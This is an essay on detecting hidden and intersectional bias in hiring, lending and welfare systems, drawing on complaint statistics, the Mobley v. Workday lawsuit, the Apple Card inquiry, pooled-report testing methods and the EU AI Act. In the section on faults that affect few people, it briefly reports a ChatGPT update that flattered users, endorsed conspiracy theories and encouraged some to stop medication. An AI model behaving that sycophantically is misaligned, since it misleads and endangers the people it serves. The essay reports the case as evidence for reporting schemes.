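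EU data protection law forbids firms to process "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so a firm can usually compare women over 50 with other applicants, but it needs an exception to compare Black women over 50.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 created such an exception for developers checking high-risk systems for bias, and a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, widened it in a new Article 4a. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* allows the use of sensitive data for high-risk systems only "to the extent strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, organisations that use high-risk systems, and developers and users of other AI systems,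 may also process such data exceptionally. The bias must be likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, also describes Article 4a as a legal basis for exceptional use. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that ordinary data protection law still applies outside such exceptions.

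The change is contested. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities had asked in January 2026 for clear limits and robust safeguards. The digital rights network EDRi argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the final amendment weakens or complicates the safeguards on sensitive data. The concern is reasonable, because an employer could use a file of applicants' ethnic origins to discriminate. But without such a file, an auditor looking for discrimination can only guess who belongs to which group. Article 4a settles part of the legal question, but allowing a firm to use the data doesn't oblige applicants to provide them.

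### An attribute nobody recorded

Even if everyone answered every question, the answers would not reveal a group that no question covers. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job by playing online games, and 40 of them have a hand tremor that slows their clicks. The tool selects 480 of the other 960 (50%) but only 4 of the 40 (10%). The employer has recorded race, sex and age, but not tremor. If people with a tremor are spread evenly across those groups, the tool selects 48.4% of applicants in every race, sex and age band, and in every combination of them. An auditor using the methods of Kearns, Hébert-Johnson, Boxer and their colleagues would not find this bias, even with a larger sample.

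A recorded attribute sometimes gives a faint clue. If 20 of the 40 applicants who had difficulty with the games were among 100 applicants over 60, the tool would select 42% of the over-60s and 49% of everyone else. An auditor might notice that seven-point gap, though with so few older applicants it could easily be chance. Age would be the obvious explanation, but correcting for it would raise the scores of 80 people who had no difficulty with the games.

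Roy and colleagues showed that an audit can fail when it examines the wrong features. They built artificial medical data in which they knew the cause of every disparity, and used it to test a diagnostic that checks whether a model relies on proxies. The diagnostic classified all 144 controlled cases correctly. When they gave it the wrong list of proxies, it missed all 48 cases in which the model was the cause, without producing a warning. Auditors working with real data have no correct list to compare theirs against.

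The applicants with a tremor know they have it, but the employer's records don't show it. Each of them sees only their own rejection, and because the tool rejects half of all applicants, they have little reason to suspect the games.

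## Complaints as the way hidden bias comes to light

An applicant who is turned down for a job because a hand tremor slowed them in an online game can complain only if they know that software scored the game and suspect that the score was unfair. They must also find an official or a court that will look into it, and be willing to spend time and money and perhaps damage their reputation.

### Why few people complain

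Each of these conditions reduces the number of harmed people who complain. Suppose a biased tool wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants. If 20% of them know about the tool, 10% of those suspect it, 20% of those find somewhere to complain and 10% of those do so, the expected number of complaints is 0.4. The percentages are invented to illustrate why a lack of complaints is poor evidence of fairness. With an average of 0.4 complaints, the tool would receive none about 67% of the time. An official who initially saw a 50% chance that the tool was biased should still put that chance at 40% after receiving no complaints, even assuming that nobody ever complains about a fair tool.

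Job applicants find it especially hard to suspect bias because rejection is normal. Workday sells recruiting software to large employers, and job seekers are suing it for discrimination. The news outlet Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, gives the plaintiffs' figures, which come from a Workday witness. In 2024, people submitted more than 356 million applications through the software, and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. At that rate, someone who applies for five jobs and gets none of them learns almost nothing about the software.

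Even people who believe they have suffered discrimination usually keep quiet. In *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes* (1980–81), Richard Miller and Austin Sarat used a survey of US households to study how people responded to serious grievances. About 72% of people with a grievance of any kind took it up with the other side, but only 29% of those with a grievance about discrimination did. The survey is more than four decades old, and it left out people who suffered discrimination without noticing, a group that software probably makes larger.

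The people who made the best-known complaints about algorithms had seen more results than most people do. One had received over 100 rejections, and another could compare his credit limit with his wife's. The parents whom Amsterdam's welfare model disadvantaged could not make such comparisons, and none of them had complained.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to publish a yearly bias audit of certain hiring tools, relies on complaints for enforcement. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), the law gives the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection no power to look for violations and gives applicants no right to sue. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published the study.

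A year later, in June 2025, the department's commissioner told the city council that it still had not received a significant number of complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Mayuga also testified that the department had no expertise in artificial intelligence or discrimination, and the city had given it no new resources to make up for that when it passed the law.

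A lack of complaints could mean that employers were obeying the law. To check, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices about five months after the law took effect. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices. Consumer Reports, which took part in the study, reports in *New Research* that of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city at the time, 14 (5%) had posted an audit and 12 (4%) a notice.

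These low figures don't prove that employers were breaking the law, because each employer decides whether the law covers it. Two employers could use identical software and have different legal duties because their recruiters rely on it to different degrees. An employer with no public audit might also have no such tool, be unaware of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

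An applicant who wants to complain faces the same problem with less help. The students knew what to look for and spent up to half an hour on each employer, but most found the search difficult and frustrating. Some audits were in a website's footer, others in a list of frequently asked questions or a downloadable file.

The published audits may also give too favourable a picture. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8, and the researchers suspect that employers with worse results kept them private. Wright and colleagues calculate that an employer that breaks the law every day for a year faces a fine of at most $547,500. Publishing evidence of a disparity could lead to a much more expensive discrimination lawsuit.

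The study covers only the law's first months, so more employers may have posted audits since. But even a successful complaint under this law would do little for most people harmed by a biased tool, because it could get an employer to publish the missing audit but not to change the tool. According to Consumer Reports, the researchers proposed that the law cover every tool that ranks applicants, however much weight recruiters give it, and that employers file their audits in a central database. Officials could then look for missing audits without waiting for an applicant to notice.

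### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched complaint about a hiring tool is Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday. Mobley is Black, is over 40 and has depression and anxiety. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's software, and that all of them turned him down. He filed a charge with the EEOC in June 2021. The agency dismissed it in November 2022 and told him he could sue, which he did in February 2023. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

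Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the lawsuit in January 2024 because it had not shown how Workday could be legally responsible for employers' decisions, or identified a practice that caused a disparity. Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a case history, recounts that in July she dismissed an amended version's claims of intentional discrimination but allowed its claims of disparate impact to go ahead. Her reasons for allowing the latter included "the sheer number of rejections" and their timing, since some had arrived outside business hours and within an hour of an application.

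These facts were enough to start a lawsuit, but they are weak evidence of bias. A rejection in the middle of the night suggests that a computer sent it, but a computer could reject someone for lacking a required licence. The number of rejections means little without knowing how likely Mobley was to get each job. At Workday's average of one offer for every 13 applications, only about one person in 2,700 would be turned down 100 times in a row. Someone with a 2% chance of getting each job would have a 13% chance of 100 straight rejections, even without bias.

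Mobley has three attributes that the lawsuit concerns, but it doesn't treat them as a combination. Winston Cooks' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), which his lawyers filed, proposes three separate groups of applicants:

- African Americans;
- people over 40;
- people with a diagnosed mental health or cognitive condition who had to take a Workday-branded cognitive or personality test.

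Mobley could belong to more than one of these groups, but his lawyers would have to prove harm to each group as a whole. A lawsuit brought by a Black man over 40 could therefore miss a bias that affects only Black people over 40, because the average gaps by race and by age might each be small enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule.

The groups are probably separate partly because one statute covers race, another age and a third disability. They remained separate as the case grew. In November 2025, Mobley asked to add three more plaintiffs and claims of sex discrimination, and the list of people allegedly harmed became Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. One of the new plaintiffs, FaithLinh Rowe, later tried to claim discrimination as an Asian American. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood)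 reports that Lin dismissed that claim in June 2026 because the earlier complaints had mentioned only Black applicants and she had not given permission to add another group. The suspicions of the first person to complain can therefore limit which groups a case covers.

Another new plaintiff, who has cancer and asthma, had to explain how the software could have detected her illness. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* reports that Lin dismissed that claim in March 2026 because nothing in the complaint suggested that the tools could do so. The plaintiff then added that software could infer poor health from medical leave or from patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. Lin let the claim go ahead but has not ruled on whether Workday's tools make such inferences.

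### What the lawsuit has uncovered

The lawsuit has made it much easier for others to come forward. Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) allowed Mobley's lawyers to notify applicants aged 40 and over whom Workday's software had scored, sorted, ranked or screened since September 2020 but not recommended. Workday objected that this could mean notifying hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to leave people uninformed.

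More than 15,000 people had joined the lawsuit by November 2026. Before the notice, only Mobley and four others had come forward, which suggests that ignorance of the software and the cost of suing had held many people back. But joining an existing lawsuit costs little and might bring compensation, so the number who joined doesn't show how many were harmed. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) points out that Mobley had to meet only a low standard at this stage.

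The plaintiffs have had less success getting the figures that would settle the question. Workday has tested its own software for bias, but in May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that the plaintiffs could not have the test data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, explain that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. CDF Labor Law (2026) adds that Workday did not have to hand over its customers' applicant data either, because its contracts did not give it enough control over that data. Workday did have to produce the reports it had made to the government on its own workforce, but those can't show how the software treated applicants at other companies.

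On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to stop the plaintiffs from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its two filings. Workday says it only supplies the software and that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. The lawsuit challenges three features, which two companies built and trained on different data. Each customer chooses whether to turn them on. Workday also says there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 people who joined. It has previously said that its tools assess qualifications, not protected characteristics.

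Workday's most damaging argument is that the plaintiffs met with rejection or silence both from employers that used the challenged features and from those that didn't. The plaintiffs described applying to 112 employers that had turned on at least one feature and nearly 500 that had not. If Workday is right, a long run of rejections is not evidence that the AI was responsible. But showing that the AI was fair would require comparing how often the features recommended older and younger applicants of similar ability. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained doesn't include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the alleged disparities.

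Judge Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027, more than five years after Mobley complained to the EEOC. Nobody outside Workday has seen a comparison like the one Bommasani and colleagues made for another vendor.

Some of Workday's customers have said they know of no problem. A spokesman for Baltimore County said in CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims* that the county "has not identified any issues" of bias in its use of the software. That is reassuring only if the county has compared the results for different groups.

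### The Apple Card

A complaint can also be sincere, well publicised and apparently mistaken. In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that the Apple Card, a credit card issued by the bank Goldman Sachs, had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit. The couple filed joint tax returns, and her credit score was higher than his. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak said he had received ten times his own wife's limit. Few people know another customer's finances well enough to make such a comparison.

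New York's Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and interviewed people who had complained. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no unlawful discrimination against women, either deliberate or through disparate impact, because women received similar terms to men with similar credit records. The report did criticise the bank's customer service and its failure to explain its decisions clearly.

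The two conclusions differed because they rested on different comparisons. The couples assumed that people who share their money should get the same limit. The bank judged each person's own credit record, and a husband and wife can have very different ones. For example, if a couple's loans and cards are all in his name, she may have little credit history, however much they own together.

The regulator's finding is much stronger evidence about the bank's treatment of women than the cases of a handful of couples, but it depends on accepting individual credit records as a fair basis for comparison. If past discrimination or family custom left women with thinner records, a bank could treat similar records alike and still give women less credit. The finding is therefore better evidence on the legal question than on the broader question of whether the system was fair to wives. The complaints were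 still useful because they led the regulator to check figures that no customer could have obtained.

### Who found the bias

At least one complaint about hiring software exposed a bias against people with a particular combination of attributes. Consumer Reports describes a case that a tutoring company settled with the EEOC in 2023, in which the agency accused it of using software that rejected women over 55 and men over 60. Such software would reject a woman of 57 but not a man of 57 or a woman of 50. According to the EEOC's court filing, one applicant applied twice with different birth dates and otherwise identical details, and was offered an interview only when she gave the later date. This was in effect a paired test, and it worked because the software followed a fixed rule. A model that slightly lowers older people's scores might give the same answer both times.

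Sorting the main cases by who first found or alleged the bias gives the following result.

| Found or alleged by | Cases |
|---|---|
| Researchers | The hospital score that predicted cost; tax audits of Black Americans; the child-protection tool in Allegheny County; hiring games that disadvantaged Black applicants for particular jobs; face programs that did worst on darker-skinned women; a language model that marked down Black men |
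| Journalists | COMPAS's higher false positive rate for Black defendants; Amsterdam's wrongful flagging of parents |
| The operator | Amsterdam's nationality gap before release; the reversed gaps in its pilot |
| People affected | The tutoring company's age limits (settled); Workday's tools (unproved); the Apple Card (no unlawful discrimination found) |

Ten of the 13 cases came to light without a complaint, including two clear cases of intersectional bias, one in face analysis and one in résumé scoring. Intersectional bias therefore does not always go undetected until someone complains, and in these cases researchers have revealed more bias than complaints have.

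We can't use the table to estimate what share of all hidden bias each group finds. Researchers publish their results, while a company may settle a complaint privately, and the table can't include a bias that nobody has noticed. The cases also reflect what outsiders could examine. Researchers could submit photographs to the face programs and résumés to the language model as often as they liked. ProPublica, the hospital researchers, and Bommasani and colleagues all obtained records of real cases. The plaintiffs suing Workday have neither its customers' records nor its bias tests. When a system is closed in this way, a complaint may be the only thing that leads anyone outside the company to examine it.

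## Pooling reports and monitoring systems after release

A complaint about a hiring tool usually concerns one decision, which is weak evidence of how the tool treats a group. A regulator that collects hundreds of complaints about the same tool can check whether a disproportionate number come from, say, Black women over 50. The organisation using the tool can look for the same pattern in its own records without waiting for anyone to complain.

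### Comparing reports with the population

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that needs only the reports and the make-up of the population the system affects. The administrator lists the subgroups in advance, such as every combination of race, sex and age band, and works out each one's share of that population. People who believe the system has harmed them then send in reports that include these details. If Black women over 50 make up 10% of applicants and 17.5% of the people reporting, their share of reports is 1.75 times their share of applicants.

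A subgroup can be over-represented because its members suffer more harm or because they report more readily:

over-representation = relative harm × relative reporting

Relative harm is the subgroup's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative reporting is the subgroup's number of reports per case of harm, including mistaken reports, divided by the average number. If the administrator assumes that no subgroup over-reports by more than 25%, then a subgroup over-represented in the reports by a factor of 1.75 must suffer at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average rate of harm.

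The following table shows how much that assumption matters. In each case, 1,000 of 10,000 applicants belong to the subgroup, the tool wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants overall, and the administrator receives 200 reports.

| Relative harm | Relative reporting | Members wrongly rejected | Reports from members | Over-representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.25 | 140 | 35 | 1.75 |
| 1.0 | 1.75 | 100 | 35 | 1.75 |
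| 2.0 | 0.5 | 200 | 20 | 1.00 |

A subgroup that suffers only average harm but reports it 1.75 times as readily looks exactly like one that suffers 1.4 times the average. A subgroup that suffers twice the average harm but is half as likely to report it goes undetected, because its members make up 10% of the applicants and send 10% of the reports. This is a realistic danger, since most people who believe they have suffered discrimination never raise it. So an alarm is evidence of harm if the assumption about reporting is sound, but a lack of alarms is poor evidence that the system is fair.

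Dai and colleagues also show how to estimate the rate of harm itself, which requires stronger assumptions. Suppose a subgroup's harmed members report at twice the population's average rate, and its other members report at the average rate. If the subgroup as a whole reports at 1.5 times the average, half its members must have been harmed, because (1.5 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 0.5. The administrator can't learn either group's reporting rate from the reports alone.

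### Testing as reports arrive

A regulator will want to act as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which means checking it after every report. Ordinary statistical tests don't account for repeated checks. If a single test has a 5% risk of a false alarm and an analyst runs it at ten evenly spaced points as the data come in, the overall risk is about 19%, and it grows with further checks.

One of the methods that Dai and colleagues use avoids this problem by treating the test as a series of bets. The program opens an imaginary account containing €1 for each subgroup and bets that the next report will come from one of its members. After each report, it updates the account:

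new balance = old balance × [1 + λ(x − βm)]

Here x is 1 if the report comes from a member of the subgroup and 0 if it doesn't, m is the subgroup's share of the population, and β is the over-representation the administrator will tolerate. The size of the bet, λ, is between 0 and 1, and the program adjusts it based on the reports as they come in.

If a subgroup makes up 10% of the population, β is 1.5 and λ is 1, each report from a member raises the balance by 85% and each report from anyone else lowers it by 15%. If members send 15% of the reports, which is just within the tolerated level, the gains and losses cancel out on average. The chance of the balance ever reaching €10 is then provably at most 10%, however long the test runs. An administrator who accepts a 10% risk of a false alarm can therefore raise the alarm at €10.

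To correct for testing many subgroups, the administrator multiplies the target by the number of subgroups, so 29 subgroups require a balance of €290. This correction requires few extra reports because the balance compounds. If members send 30% of the reports, the account takes about 80 reports to reach €290 and about 33 more to reach €2,900, the target for 290 subgroups.

The size of the subgroup matters much more. If the subgroup made up 1% of the population and sent 3% of the reports, it would be just as over-represented, but the account would need about 960 reports to reach €290. Pooling reports therefore doesn't overcome the shortage of data on small intersectional subgroups, though a regulator can keep adding reports from every employer that uses the same tool.

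### Vaccine reports and mortgage refusals

Dai and colleagues first tried the method on a problem whose answer they already knew. COVID-19 vaccines raised the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, mainly among young men. The US government's vaccine database, VAERS, collects reports of side effects from patients, health workers and manufacturers. The researchers took the myocarditis reports in the order they arrived and tested 29 subgroups defined by age and sex.

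With β set at 2, the betting method flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, which the database had reached by 23 March 2021. It flagged boys and young men aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, reached by 8 May. With β set at 3, it needed 80 reports for the older group and 302 for the younger. Doctors had begun to describe individual cases early that year, but only later studies confirmed that young men faced the greatest risk.

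With hindsight, the researchers knew to look for myocarditis. They lacked figures on vaccination by age and sex together, so they multiplied the separate shares, which assumes the balance of men and women was the same at every age. A doctor who diagnoses an inflamed heart also has much clearer evidence of a problem than a job applicant who is rejected.

In their second trial, Dai and colleagues studied mortgage lending. Journalists at The Markup had found racial disparities in 2019 US mortgage approvals that persisted after accounting for applicants' finances. Dai and colleagues used data on 183,000 applicants to three of the largest lenders and defined 115 subgroups by race, sex and age. They counted a refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. No reports existed, so they simulated them in three ways and ran each simulation 100 times.

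| Who is most likely to report | Reports before first alarm, β = 1.2 | Relative harm of the subgroup flagged | Reports before first alarm, β = 1.8 | Relative harm of the subgroup flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| All refused applicants equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Refused applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

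In all three simulations, the subgroups the method flagged first suffered well above the average harm, although the averages don't show the subgroups' race, sex or age. The test also worked when most reports came from people whose finances could explain the refusal. A faster method, whose guarantee holds only approximately, was less reliable. In one setting it flagged subgroups after 271 reports, but they suffered on average only 1.05 times the average harm.

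A weakness of the definition of harm is that the rate of harm depends partly on the share of a subgroup that is financially healthy. Suppose a lender refuses 10% of financially healthy applicants from each of two groups, but 60% of one group is financially healthy and only 30% of the other. The rates of harm are then 6% and 3%, so the test could flag the wealthier group even though the lender treats financially healthy applicants from both groups alike.

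The larger uncertainty is whether enough people would report. The mortgage test needed at least 400 reports with the betting method. About two years after New York City's law on hiring tools took effect, it had not produced a significant number of complaints.

### Faults that affect few people

A test of listed subgroups can find bias only in the subgroups its administrator thought to list. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader scheme in which people also describe what went wrong in their own words. All reports concern one named system. The administrator pools them over time, and a pattern leads to action, such as withdrawing an update or starting an investigation. The researchers knew of no such public scheme in mainstream use for AI.

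In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged some people to stop taking their medication. Users posted examples on social media, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. No formal reporting scheme was necessary because the fault affected people of every kind, and the examples were often funny or shocking enough to spread.

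A biased hiring tool is unlikely to attract that kind of attention. In the earlier example, a job test based on online games rejected 36 of the 40 applicants with a hand tremor. If one in ten rejected applicants sent in a report, about four reports would come from people with a tremor and 48 from everyone else. The subgroup test could not flag the four reports, because the employer doesn't know what share of its applicants has a tremor. But an official who read four descriptions of shaking hands and a clicking game might suspect a connection, and could then ask people with and without a tremor to play the game.

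Thousands of reports are impractical to read one by one, but software can group similar descriptions. Researchers working with a hospital system used this method on clinicians' comments about a tool that writes up medical appointments, and found types of error that could affect patient safety.

The best-known collections of AI failures are useful for learning what kinds of harm occur. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, the OECD's monitor gathers news headlines from around the world, and MIT's AI Risk Repository adds labels to the Incident Database's entries. Most entries are news events, and they concern many different systems. One entry records that police in New Orleans used banned facial-recognition software. The collections can't show how often one system harms a particular subgroup, because they don't count the people it affected, and four rejected applicants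 with a tremor would rarely make the news.

Even many individual reports achieve little if nobody pools them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted from patterns in those complaints, although academics have found worrying ones. Officials who run the vaccine database, by contrast, look for side effects that people report unusually often.

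In 2021, Mozilla pooled data from volunteers to study YouTube's recommendations. Mozilla found that the recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of the videos people regretted watching, and that people who didn't speak English were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result.

That outcome shows why it is hard to choose an administrator. A developer can fix the system but may ignore or conceal what it finds. A customer, such as a hospital, can change how its staff use the system and press the developer for improvements. A regulator or charity is more independent but has little information beyond the reports, and charities often struggle to fund such projects for long. Any of them may also receive organised floods of false reports, as happens with online reviews. For hiring tools, a regulator seems the best choice,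 because it can demand the applicant figures needed for the comparison and has less reason than the vendor to keep a bad result private.

### Monitoring without complaints

An employer or agency that keeps records of its decisions can calculate each group's selection rate every month. These rates count people who never complain as well as those who do, provided that the records include each person's group. Dai and colleagues cite methods by Chugg and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues for running such checks continuously on a live system.

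The operator has to decide how large a gap should raise an alarm. Suppose a fair tool selects half of all applicants, and 100 people from each of two groups apply every month. Chance alone will push the impact ratio below 0.8 in about one month in nine. An operator that used the four-fifths rule as a monthly alarm would have roughly a three-in-four chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

Waiting for a full year's data makes false alarms very unlikely but can hide a new bias. If an update in October cut one group's selection rate from 50% to 35%, the impact ratio would be 0.70 for the last three months but 0.93 for the whole year. The tool would pass a yearly audit like New York's. The operator can avoid this by starting a new count after each update. It can also set two thresholds, a low one for having an analyst examine the data and a higher one for suspending the tool.

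Selection rates are available immediately, but error rates depend on outcomes that may take months or years. A lender that wants to know who defaults within a year can't fully check today's decisions until a year has passed, and early results can mislead. Suppose a welfare agency's model flags 100 claims from each of two groups, and 40 in each group are sound. Investigators clear the sound claims within a month. They also prove the bad ones within a month in group A, whose records are online, but take six months in group B, whose records are on paper. After one month, 40% of the closed cases in group A are false alarms, compared with 100% in group B, although the model's flags were wrong equally often in both groups. The agency should wait the full six months before comparing the groups.

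A gap can also appear because the mix of applicants has changed. Suppose a tool selects 60% of experienced applicants and 30% of beginners, whether they belong to group A or group B. If half of each group is experienced, the tool selects 45% of both groups. If a recruitment campaign then attracts many beginners from group B, so that only 10% of its applicants are experienced, group B's selection rate falls to 33% and the impact ratio to 0.73.

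To find out whether the tool has changed, the analyst can apply its current rates for experienced applicants and beginners to the original mix of applicants. Here the result is still 45%, so only the applicants have changed. If the recalculated rate had also fallen, the tool would be the likely cause. The employer still has to decide whether experience is a fair reason for the gap. When the bias in Amsterdam's welfare model reversed during the pilot, the city would have needed the same kind of comparison to distinguish a change in the applicants from a fault in the model.

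Repeating a paired test avoids these problems because it needs neither outcomes nor real applicants. An employer can send the same 1,000 pairs of résumés through its tool every month and after every update. Any change in the results beyond random variation in the tool's answers must come from the tool. If the two résumés get different answers in 50 pairs, chance is an unlikely explanation only if the tool favours the same group in at least 33 of them, a gap of 1.6 percentage points across all 1,000 pairs.

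A developer that knows the test résumés can adjust its model to pass, so the tester should keep them secret and regularly add new ones. Even then, résumé tests would not reveal a problem like the one with hand tremors.

Chatbot developers can also learn from their users' conversations. Anthropic's Clio, which Dai and colleagues describe, groups conversations with the chatbot Claude to find uses the company did not anticipate. The groups show what people use Claude for, but people's own reports are a better guide to what they consider harmful.

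### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires some monitoring of high-risk systems, which include tools for hiring, credit scoring and deciding on welfare benefits. Four of its articles are relevant to how hidden bias might be discovered.

| Article | Who has the duty or right | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | The developer | Monitoring the system's performance throughout its life |
| 73 | The developer | Reporting serious incidents to the national authority |
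| 85 | Anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act | Complaining to the national authority |
| 86 | A person whom a decision seriously affects | Obtaining an explanation from the organisation that used the system |

Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, developers must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" relevant data, which may come from their customers. The effort must be proportionate to the system's risks. The article doesn't specify which figures to calculate, so a developer could monitor overall accuracy closely and never compare subgroups. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), replaces a planned binding template for monitoring plans with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. It also lets users of high-risk systems process sensitive data, but this permission doesn't oblige them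 to look for bias.

Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination can qualify. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a developer must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it or was reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for the most widespread breaches. The developer must then investigate and correct the problem, and the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

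These deadlines suit a sudden failure better than a hidden bias. The 15 days begin when the developer or its customer becomes aware of the incident, and a company that has never compared subgroups may not become aware of any discrimination. Incident reports will therefore reveal little of this bias unless the monitoring under Article 72 compares subgroups.

Complaints could fill part of that gap. Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* explains that both people and organisations can complain, so a trade union or charity could complain on behalf of applicants who each saw only their own rejection. None of the four articles requires the authorities to compare the people who complain with the population a system affects, a comparison that would turn separate complaints into evidence about a subgroup.

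The right to an explanation covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to RGPD's *Article 86*, the organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The consumer group BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people can't challenge unfair decisions without this information. An explanation would tell an applicant that software had scored the games, but not that it had rejected 90% of people with a tremor, unless the employer had measured that.

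Most of this will take time to have an effect. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk, set requirements for them and place the main duties on developers and users. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The four articles in the table were not postponed and formally took effect on 2 August 2026. But the duties on monitoring, incident reports and explanations all concern high-risk systems, so they will probably have little practical force until the classification rules apply. People can already complain about breaches of the parts of the Act that do apply, such as its bans on certain uses.

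Under the European Union's amended rules, the Act does not cover high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules take effect unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private employer could therefore keep using a hiring model released in November 2027 without the model being subject to any of the Act's monitoring duties, although discrimination law would still apply.
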